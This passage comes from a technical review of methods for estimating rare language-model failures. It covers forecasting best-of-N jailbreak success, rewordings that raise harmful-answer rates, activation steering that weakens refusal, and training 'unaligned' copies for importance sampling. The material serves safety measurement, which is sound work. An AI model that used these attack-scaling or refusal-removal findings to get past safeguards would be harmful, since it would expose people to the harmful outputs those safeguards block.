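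−log(pass@*k*) ≈ *C* · Γ(*b*) · *k*^(−*b*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse is also true, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form. When *b* is below 1, as in all six fits, the density rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. There is always another group of prompts, more resistant than the last, that has barely begun to break.

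One model in the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The share of prompts that had not yet jailbroken it fell faster than any power of *k*. Every prompt succeeded within the 10,000 attempts allowed, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the decline.

Other prompt sets may not have the density near zero that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this density may partly reflect how people build benchmarks, since they aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pursue a neat pattern such as a power law. The exponent *b* therefore describes a model together with a set of prompts, like the slope in the Gumbel-tail method.

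### The Beta-Binomial model

To forecast pass@*k*, one can assume a shape for the distribution of *p* and fit it to the test results. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

*p*^(α−1) · (1 − *p*)^(β−1).

The parameter α sets the behaviour near *p* = 0 and β the behaviour near *p* = 1. If a prompt's *p* comes from this distribution, the number of successes *s* in *n* attempts follows a *Beta-Binomial* distribution:

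P(*s*) = (*n* choose *s*) · B(*s* + α, *n* − *s* + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The tester looks for the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A prompt with no successes counts as evidence that some values of *p* are small, without the tester having to set any of them to zero.

The unbroken share after *k* attempts then has an exact formula, with a simple approximation for large *k*:

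Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+*k*) / [Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+*k*)] ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · *k*^(−α).

This is a power law with exponent α. The table shows the unbroken share for α = 0.4 and β = 4, where the average elicitation probability is 9.1%, and for a set in which every prompt has a probability of 9.1%.

| Attempts per prompt | Unbroken, Beta distribution | Unbroken, all prompts at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% |
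| 100 | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 4% | practically 0 |

A test with one attempt per prompt could not distinguish the two sets.

### Curve fits and adaptive sampling

Before the Beta-Binomial model, researchers usually calculated pass@*k* for each *k* up to *n*, plotted the results on logarithmic axes and extended a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give four reasons why this goes wrong when data are scarce. The points all come from the same attempts, so they lack the independence that ordinary regression requires. They also differ in precision. Some datasets follow no power law, and in others the power law may appear only at values of *k* larger than those tested.

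Suppose, as an example of the last problem, that the unbroken share after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.2. The first term is larger at first, but it shrinks faster, so the second eventually dominates. The share falls from 100% after one attempt to 15% after ten, and a straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.4% after 1,000 attempts. The actual share is 2.6%, about seven times as high.

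Kazdan and colleagues compared forecasting methods on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests from AdvBench, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They used an average of one to 100 attempts per problem to forecast success within 10 to 1,000 attempts. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier estimated exponents by sorting the observed success rates into bins and fitting a Beta distribution. This method put too many problems near *p* = 0, so it underestimated success at large *k*. The Beta-Binomial forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets.

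Those forecasts also used adaptive sampling, in which the next attempt always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, if there is a tie, to the one with the fewest attempts. This favours hard problems, because learning whether *p* is 25% or 75% barely improves the estimate of pass@1,000 when either problem will certainly be solved by then. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of attempts for a problem is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)^(2*k*−1). That number is greatest at *p* = 1/(2*k*), or one in 2,000 when *k* is 1,000.

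The benefit of adaptive sampling is less clear. In a simulation with 64 problems and an average of four attempts each, it cut the Beta-Binomial method's typical error in pass@1,000 from about 0.4 percentage points to 0.2. Replacing the binned fit with the Beta-Binomial one reduced the error far more, from 17 points to 0.4 with even sampling. However, the simulated success probabilities were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution (α = β = 1), so the method's central assumption held exactly. Adaptive sampling helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones and did little when most problems were hard. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the effect of adaptive sampling from that of the better fit.

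A set of prompts from a well-guarded model would presumably resemble the mostly hard case, where adaptive sampling gains least.

### Forecasting jailbreaks from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested the Beta-Binomial approach only on jailbreaks. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and three automated attacks, ranging from random changes to the text to a model trained to write jailbreaks. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and two judges assessed the responses, giving 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then drew 100 of those attempts at random and used them to forecast success within 1,000 attempts.

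Their preferred forecast takes only α from the fitted model. It starts from the unbroken share observed after *n* attempts and applies the power law from there:

unbroken share after *N* ≈ unbroken share after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 25% × 0.1^0.4, or about 10%, will still be unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Starting from an observed value reduces the forecast error when the Beta distribution fits poorly.

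The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut of putting observed success rates into the formula. The largest error was 6 points, when the forecast was 82.5%, the shortcut gave 67.0% and the true success rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate the risk.

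Some easy cases also lower the average error. In five of the 12 combinations, more than 98% of requests broke within 1,000 attempts, which leaves little room for error in percentage points. Relative errors in the unbroken share could be much larger. In one of these cases, the forecast share was 0.29% and the true share was 0.03%.

The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. The paper's formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although the paper comments that it grows quickly. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 71% of the unbroken requests still unbroken when α = 0.15, but only 15% when α = 0.81. Differences like these can change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than adding a specially generated ending to the request, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

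Feng and colleagues also tested whether the Beta distribution fitted the success counts. It passed in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many requests almost always or almost never succeeded. Some requests may be unbreakable by a given attack, in which case the success rate levels off below 100%. The Beta distribution cannot represent such requests, because it implies that every request eventually breaks. The paper describes an extended model in which a fixed share of requests has *p* = 0, but 100 failed attempts can barely distinguish a *p* of zero from a *p* of one in a million.

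### False alarms accumulate

The judge's accuracy matters more as the number of attempts grows, because a single false alarm makes a prompt count as broken. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts, about 63% of prompts will appear broken even if the model never misbehaves. False alarms also keep every prompt's measured elicitation probability from falling much below the false-alarm rate, which hides the highly resistant prompts on which the power law depends.

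Real judges disagree enough for this to matter. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the random-text attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 97.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a much larger gap for harmful requests repeated unchanged. The success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

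### What *n* attempts can determine

Every forecast beyond *n* attempts has so far relied on an assumed shape for the distribution of *p*. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that such forecasts generally need some assumption of this kind, however many prompts the test includes.

A test with *n* attempts per prompt yields the share of prompts with each number of successes from 0 to *n*. Each share is the average, over prompts, of a polynomial in *p* of degree *n*. Even with unlimited prompts, the tester would learn only the first *n* moments of the distribution of *p*, which are the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*ⁿ. The unbroken share after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which contains powers of *p* up to *p*ᵏ, so when *k* is larger than *n*, it depends on averages that the test did not measure.

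A test with one attempt per prompt and a 1% failure rate shows only that the average of the elicitation probability *p* is 0.01. If *p* is 0.01 for every prompt, 63% of prompts will have produced at least one failure after 100 attempts each. If one prompt in 100 always fails and the rest never do, that share will stay at 1% however many attempts are made. The data are consistent with both extremes and any value between them.

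A second attempt at each prompt also measures the average of *p*², the share of prompts that fail both times. This is one in 10,000 in the first scenario and one in 100 in the second, so the test can distinguish them. Either result would determine the forecast exactly, because no other distribution has those averages. Singh and Singh allow for such exceptions. Most results leave a range of possible forecasts. If one prompt in 1,000 failed both times, the share broken after 100 attempts could still be from 10% to 60%.

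To see how wide the range is in practice, they took public data from Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 problems per dataset. They calculated how much 16 or 64 attempts per problem could show about the share still unsolved after 1,000, assuming an unlimited supply of similar problems. MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains programming problems.

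| Dataset and model | Unsolved after 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The ranges from 16 attempts differ greatly in width. In the second row, the top of the range is about 2,600 times the bottom, but in the third it is only about twice the bottom. With 64 attempts, all four ranges are narrow. This is encouraging for forecasts like those of Feng and colleagues, which extrapolate tenfold from 100 attempts, but the result depends on the dataset. In GSM8K, nearly all the uncertainty concerns a single problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the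 time. Because this gap is so large, the counts are enough to isolate the hard problem.

The narrow ranges also assume that the tester knows the success counts exactly, but with a realistic number of problems, chance adds more uncertainty. Singh and Singh give a simple interval that is valid for any distribution but uses only the share of problems with no successes. For the first row of the table, with 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, this interval typically runs from almost zero to 42%. An interval that used all the counts would be narrower, but they did not calculate one.

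They also checked the Beta-Binomial model against the same data, fitting it to results with 64 attempts per problem. For three of the datasets, its forecasts of the unsolved share were 6% to 43% too high, an error of one to four percentage points. For GSM8K, it forecast 0.001%, but the real figure was about 0.2%, because a smooth curve fitted to many easy problems gives almost no weight to a single very hard one. This error is tiny in percentage points, since the success rate is above 99% either way, but it would matter to someone who needed to know whether any prompt remained unbroken.

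### Which extra data help

Adding prompts makes the measured averages more precise, while adding attempts per prompt makes more averages measurable, so neither can replace the other. Feng and colleagues simulated ways to divide a fixed budget of 10,000 attempts and found that ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts gave the most precise estimate of α. This design is sensible if the distribution is a Beta. If it isn't, the design gives a precise estimate of the wrong curve, and only further attempts at the same prompts would expose the error.

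As a rough guide, the troublesome prompts are those with *p* between 1/*k* and 1/*n*, which produce few successes in the test but are likely to break by the *k*th attempt. For a forecast of 1,000 attempts from 16, this means elicitation probabilities between 0.1% and about 6%. However, the number of such prompts does not determine the width of the range. Singh and Singh simulated datasets that differed only in their easy problems and found that the relative width varied by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts per problem. They recommend calculating the range itself and reporting it alongside any forecast that assumes a particular shape.

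Adaptive sampling makes more attempts on the prompts where they are useful, but the simple calculation of the range no longer applies because the number of attempts varies by prompt. Even when sampling concentrates on hard prompts, it still requires an assumption about the prompts that have never succeeded.

Forecasts based on other distributions can also succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models the average elicitation probability of each prompt as approximately log-normal, which implies fewer extremely resistant prompts than a Beta distribution does. The power-law exponent then rises slowly with the number of attempts, so the share of prompts that have not yet elicited the behaviour eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. For small open models, Biroli fitted this distribution to at most 100 variations of each prompt and correctly extrapolated to 10,000. Two curves that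 agree over the first 100 attempts can differ substantially after a million, so the choice of distribution matters most for the longest forecasts.

Nobody has tested whether any of these shapes holds when extrapolated that far. Kazdan and colleagues note that 10,000 attempts per problem are too few to measure elicitation probabilities below about one in 10,000, and that large developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. All the methods also assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, so an attacker who learns from refusals may succeed more often than forecast, even if the assumed shape is right.

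## Estimating one prompt's failure rate with a less safe copy of the model

Forecasts for more prompts or more attempts start from elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by naive sampling can take many millions of responses. Importance sampling can sometimes cut this to thousands by drawing responses from a second model, usually a copy of the target with weaker safeguards, which fails much more often.

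### Sampling from one model to measure another

Take a fixed prompt, and let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the target model gives response *x*. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the judge counts *x* as a failure and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum over all possible responses

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) · *h*(*x*).

Now take a second model, the *proposal model*, which gives response *x* with probability *Q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

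*p* = Σ *Q*(*x*) · [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] · *h*(*x*).

This is an average over responses from the proposal model, so a tester can estimate it by drawing *N* responses from that model and calculating

estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum over responses of *w*(*xᵢ*) · *h*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

The ratio *w* is the *importance weight*. If the proposal model gives a failing response a thousand times as often as the target does, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

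Suppose the target fails twice in a million responses, and the proposal model makes every failing response exactly 100,000 times as likely. The proposal model then fails 20% of the time. A sample of 1,000 responses will contain about 200 failures, each with a weight of 0.00001, so the estimate will be about 200 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or two in a million. The typical error is about 6%. Naive sampling would need about 125 million responses to get the same error.

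The estimate is right on average if the proposal model gives some probability to every failing response the target can produce, but a single estimate can be far from that average. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give infinite variance. With text of limited length, the variance is finite but can still be very large.

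The ideal proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target produces them. Every weight would then equal *p*, so one sample would give *p* exactly. Nobody can build this model without already knowing *p*, so researchers look for approximations.

### Why long responses are harder

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it. The weight is therefore a product too:

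*w*(*x*) = the product over tokens of *P*(token | earlier tokens) / *Q*(token | earlier tokens).

The weight is easy to calculate with access to both models' token probabilities, because each model can score a finished response in a single pass. However, small differences between those probabilities compound over the response. In practice, the proposal model raises the probability of some failing responses more than others, so their weights differ. If it raised them all by the same factor, the weights would be equal and the compounding would do no harm.

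Suppose that, among failing responses, the logarithm of the ratio at each token varies by about 0.1 (roughly 10% in either direction), independently of the other tokens. After *T* tokens, the logarithm of the weight varies by about 0.1 × √*T*. Uneven weights make the sample less informative because a few heavy responses dominate the average. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, the effective sample size is e^(−0.01*T*) times the number of failures in the sample.

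| Tokens in the response | Typical variation in the weight | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 1.4 | 90% |
| 100 | factor of 2.7 | 37% |
| 400 | factor of 7.4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | factor of 24 | 0.005% |

With responses of 1,000 tokens, about 22,000 failures would provide as much information as one equally weighted failure. The two models would have to match much more closely than in this example, or differ at only a few tokens.

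### How a missed path goes unnoticed

Uneven weights are at least visible when the sample contains heavily weighted responses. A more serious problem arises when the proposal model almost never fails in one of the ways the target does.

Suppose the target can fail by two paths, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so its elicitation probability is 2 in 100,000. The proposal model follows path A half the time and path B once in a million responses. Each response that follows path A then has a weight of 0.00002, and each that follows path B has a weight of 10.

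A run of 1,000 samples will contain about 500 As, and 99.9% of runs will contain no Bs. Without a B, the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is half the true rate. Estimates from such runs will agree to within about 3%. Roughly one run in 1,000 will include a B, which adds 10/1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 500 times the true rate. The estimator is right on average only because of these rare, large overestimates.

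In a run without a B, importance sampling gives a precise estimate that is too low, and the usual checks don't reveal the problem. All the failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is as good as it can be. The weights of all the responses, including harmless ones, should average 1, but the missing path lowers that average by only 0.00001. Naive sampling would probably miss both paths in 1,000 responses, but the tester would see that there were no failures and could set a correct upper limit of about 0.3% on the model's failure rate.

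Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance sampling estimate into two parts:

variance = (*p*²/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*].

Here *r* is the proposal model's failure rate. The first term in the brackets, *event scarcity*, is small when the proposal model fails often. The second is *weight dispersion*, in which χ² measures how much the mix of failures differs between the two models. In the example, event scarcity contributes 1 and weight dispersion about 250,000. The true standard error of a 1,000-sample estimate is therefore about 16 times the elicitation probability, even though the error estimated from nearly every run is only a few percent. The corresponding total for naive sampling is 50,000, so by this measure using the proposal model is five times worse, even though it fails 25,000 times as often as the target.

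Estimating χ² from the same samples doesn't help, because the estimate is zero until a B appears. Yang and colleagues show this with an example in which most batches of samples missed the neglected failures and so greatly understated the dispersion.

### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that in many settings the number of samples required is about e^*D*. Each way the target can fail has a ratio, which is its share of the target's failures divided by its probability under the proposal model. *D* is the average logarithm of this ratio over the target's failures.

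In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for path A and 0.5/0.000001 = 500,000 for path B. The average logarithm is 6.6, which gives about 700 samples, far too few to find path B. The rule assumes that the logarithms cluster around their average, but here they are split between two extremes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that covers such cases. The number of samples must be much larger than the ratio for nearly all of the target's failures, not just for an average one. Since half of the failures in the example have a ratio of 500,000, a reliable estimate takes millions of samples. The paper also shows that the sample from the proposal model must contain many failures, but path A alone satisfies that requirement.

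These results explain when importance sampling works, but testers cannot easily apply them because the ratios depend on failures that may not have appeared yet. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small variance within the sample is not good evidence that the estimate has settled. They suggest checking whether the largest single weight makes up a large part of the total, but also give a counterexample. In it, the proposal distribution chooses evenly among many points, which all have a weight of one half except for one very heavy point. Until the sample includes that point, no weight stands out and the estimate is half the true value, as with paths A and B.

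### Steering a model towards harmful answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to whole responses from modern chat models. The researchers began with naive sampling, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreaks. For every request, they recorded the single response that each of five open models gave when it always chose the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 responses. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

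| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these responses as harmful, and such errors add up over 10,000 attempts. But the increases are large, and they show a difference between two models that looked equally safe on a single response.

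To make the proposal models, the researchers used *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. For the harmful requests, they chose a direction that weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also moves the model further from the target, which makes the weights more uneven.

Two adjustments keep the proposal model close to the target. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. If the two models are weighted equally, the ratio at a single token cannot exceed 2, although the product over 100 tokens could reach 2¹⁰⁰. The second adjustment switches to the target model after a certain number of tokens. The ratio is then 1 for every remaining token, so only the beginning of the response affects the weight. This should work well when the first words largely determine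 whether the model will refuse. The researchers used 10% of the requests to choose the steering strength and other settings for each target model, then applied those settings to all requests for that model.

With 1,000 samples per request from the proposal model, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 naive samples. The researchers estimated that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested 20 harmless prompts that invited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 that invited made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours.

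These comparisons can only confirm estimates for failures common enough to be counted in naive samples. If a request's true elicitation probability is one in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 naive samples contain no failures. The researchers left such requests out of the comparison. If one failure does occur, the naive estimate is ten times too high. Even at one in 1,000 (0.1%), where about ten failures would occur, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

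The paper nevertheless reports some far smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. That rate is too low to confirm by sampling responses and counting failures. The estimate may be correct, but a proposal model that missed the main way the target fails would also produce a very low estimate.

All five models answered without writing out their reasoning first. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge read only the final answer. That reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so uneven weights could become a much bigger problem. Conversations with several turns would also require a simulated user to write the messages between the model's replies. The method needs access to the target model's parameters, so outside testers who can only send prompts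 cannot use it.

### How much the wording matters

Estimates that needed less compute made it practical to measure how much Grok-3's rewordings changed the risk of each request. For the request that Phi-4 answered harmfully an estimated 5 times in a trillion, the riskiest rewording was "What are ways to belittle someone based on their gender?" Phi-4 answered that version harmfully an estimated 1.5 times in 1,000, about 300 million times as often.

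The exact size of that increase depends on the very low estimate for the original request, which nobody can check, but the higher estimates are easy to check by naive sampling. For each of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 responses from each target model, both to the original and to its riskiest rewording. Rewording raised the share of requests that produced a harmful response from 11% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% with Phi-4.

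Some of the rewordings were milder than the originals. One request described disputing a card payment as a way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and Grok-3's version left out the trickery. A model that complies more often with such a version is partly responding to a different request. But most of the examples in the paper are close paraphrases, and the changes in risk are too large for milder wording to explain fully. The elicitation probability of one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who might ask for the same thing.

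The researchers therefore used a set of estimates to predict the risk from prompts they had set aside. If *F*(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the predicted chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, this formula does not extrapolate beyond the test data. For any τ above the highest value in the test, *F*(τ) is 1, so the predicted chance is zero.

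The predictions were accurate for new wordings of requests already in the test set. It is still unknown whether the estimates would be accurate for unfamiliar requests.

### Training a copy to fail

Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to much rarer events. They argue that steering requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, both to find a direction and to tune the settings, and that such examples are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. Their method, *Iterative Unalignment*, trains a copy of the target model to fail more often and needs no initial examples of failure.

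The training uses a *surrogate*, a score that rises gradually as the model gets closer to failing. If the failure is writing a particular word, the surrogate can be that word's log-probability averaged over each step, which can be computed even when the model writes something else. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest basing the surrogate on the delete command, since the failure cannot happen without it.

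The surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If it also rewards some harmless responses, the proposal model wastes samples on them, but they count as zero in the estimate. Leaving out some ways of failing is worse, because training then favours the failures that the surrogate rewards and can make the others even rarer in the sample, like path B.

Training penalizes the copy for departing too far from the target's token probabilities. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns only a few easy ways to fail, and if it is too strong, failures remain rare. The training program therefore adjusts the penalty using the effective sample size of recent batches. Once training ends, the tester draws fresh samples from the copy and reweights them in the usual way.

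Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in the continuation of a short story prompt. They chose such events because they could measure the probabilities accurately without waiting for the events to happen. At every step, the model assigns the chosen token a probability, whether or not the token appears. They added up these probabilities until the token first appeared, then averaged the totals over about a million ordinary continuations. This gave reference values near one in a billion with errors of about 1%.

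The table compares the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. All the examples are from GPT-2 Small, and the figures in the first row are averages over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Naive samples | Samples after training | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 | 10 to 100 in a billion | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
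| "the", "was", "connect" in order within 10 | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and" in order within 10 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times slower) |

In the first row, computing time fell from about 25 days to 37 minutes. For events in that row's range of probabilities, it fell by an average factor of more than 800 at every level of accuracy shown and for continuations of 10, 30 and 50 tokens. With just 128 samples from a trained copy, 95% of estimates were correct to within a factor of about 15, for events as rare as one in a billion. Naive sampling was much faster in the last row because training takes the same time whether an event is rare or common.

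The savings were smaller when the event required several words, especially if they could appear in any order, because the proposal model had to cover more ways of producing them. The savings were also generally smaller for Gemma-2 than for GPT-2 Small. Both patterns are discouraging for estimating how often a large model gives harmful advice, since such advice can take many forms.

The single-word tests also used a copy that closely matched the event. Yang and colleagues then trained a copy to write "connect" and used it to estimate the probability of events that also required other words, or that accepted other words instead. The errors grew as the events differed more from what the copy had learned.

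No check on the finished copy can rule out that it misses a path to the failure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", and that the effective sample size can stay high while the true dispersion is arbitrarily large. Their experiments had reference values that would have exposed a missing path, but a developer estimating the rate of a real one-in-a-billion failure would have none. Some other methods, including the one Liu and colleagues propose, avoid building a second model by concentrating on promising partial responses from the target.

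### Extending a line from the unsafe copy to the target

A third approach from 2026, *logit path extrapolation*, also uses a less safe copy but doesn't reweight its responses. Before a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, it gives each token a score called a logit. The method averages the two models' logits, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the copy, and samples responses from the mixture. The mixture is therefore the copy at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are fairly common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α and extends a straight line to α = 1.

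A simple case shows why the line might be straight. Suppose that a single token decides whether a model complies with a harmful request, and that the unsafe copy complies 95% of the time and the target once in a million. When the two models' logits are averaged, the logarithm of the odds of complying follows an exactly straight line as the weight shifts from one model to the other. A small probability almost equals the odds, so its logarithm follows a nearly straight line too.

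| Share from the target, α | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.0001% |

A few hundred samples would be enough to roughly measure the rates at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A line through the exact values of those rates predicts about 4 in a million for the target, four times the true rate, because the curve still bends a little when the rate is near 50%. Real responses contain many tokens that could change the outcome, so a straight line isn't guaranteed, and the support for it is empirical.

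The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, using the 200 standard requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, and tried to identify which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as naive sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. It also did better than importance sampling, although the developers drew the importance samples directly from the unsafe copy, without first adjusting the copy to be closer to the target.

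The 30-fold saving is for ranking requests by risk. Multiplying every estimate by ten would not change the ranking, so the result is weak evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. A developer deciding which requests to investigate might need only the ranking, but forecasting the number of failures after release requires accurate rates.

Extrapolation can also leave out one of the ways the target fails, as one commenter on the method pointed out with an example about insults. Suppose the unsafe copy often calls the user a numbskull but almost never a buffoon. The target says "numbskull" once in a million responses and "buffoon" once in 100,000. As the share of the unsafe copy increases, "numbskull" becomes common and "buffoon" does not, so the fitted line reflects only "numbskull". It gives an estimate of one in a million, but the target's true rate of insults is 11 in a million. More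 samples from the same mixtures would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

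## Reaching rare failures in stages

Importance sampling needs a second model that fails more often. *Multilevel splitting*, which engineers often use in a version called *subset simulation*, works with the target model alone. It measures how often samples get past each of several stages on the way to a failure and multiplies those rates.

### Four stages of one in ten

The method needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes a model write a reply of more than 20,000 tokens, and a developer wants to estimate this rate. The score can be the length of the reply. In a naive test with 1,000 prompts, the expected number of failures is 0.1, so the developer would probably see none.

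With splitting, the developer starts with 250 prompts and sets the first threshold at the length that only 25 of the replies exceed. The developer keeps only the prompts that produced those 25 replies and makes randomly changed copies of them to get back to 250. If a changed prompt produces a reply below the threshold, the developer replaces it with another copy of the version before the change. The developer then repeats the procedure with a higher threshold.

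| Stage | Prompts sampled | Length that 25 of 250 replies exceed | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All prompts | 800 tokens | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Those with replies over 800 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Those with replies over 2,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Those with replies over 6,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying the rates involves no approximation, because any reply that passes 20,000 tokens has also passed the lower thresholds:

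P(over 20,000) = P(over 800) × P(over 2,000 | over 800) × P(over 6,000 | over 2,000) × P(over 20,000 | over 6,000).

Making the new prompts is difficult because exact copies of the survivors would add no information, but the changed prompts must still represent all prompts above the threshold in their natural proportions. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes under rules that eventually produce those proportions. After only a few changes, the new prompts still resemble the survivors they were copied from. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies the same cycle of discarding, copying and changing to a model's internal activations instead of to prompts.

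If the 250 prompts at each stage were independent, the typical error would be 19% for each pass rate and 38% for the final estimate. Naive sampling would need about 69,000 prompts to be as accurate. Because the prompts resemble each other, working in stages reduces the number needed by less than this suggests, but the reduction grows quickly as failures get rarer. A failure ten times rarer requires one more stage, whereas naive sampling would need ten times as many samples. For a failure with a probability of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100,000 samples are needed in stages of 20,000, compared with ten million naive samples.

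### Splitting responses as the model writes them

A language model writes one token at a time, so a program can also split a response partway through and explore several continuations of a promising beginning. Liu and colleagues do this with *Weighted Ensemble* sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt. Researchers introduced the method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other.

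The program starts with a fixed number of empty responses, called walkers, whose weights are equal and add up to 1. The target model extends each walker by a few tokens, using ordinary sampling. The program then sorts walkers with similar beginnings into bins. To give every occupied bin about the same number of walkers, it copies walkers in bins that have too few (splitting) and drops some from bins that have too many (merging). Each bin keeps its total weight, which the program divides equally among the bin's new walkers. The cycle repeats until the responses are complete. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the walkers that ended in failure.

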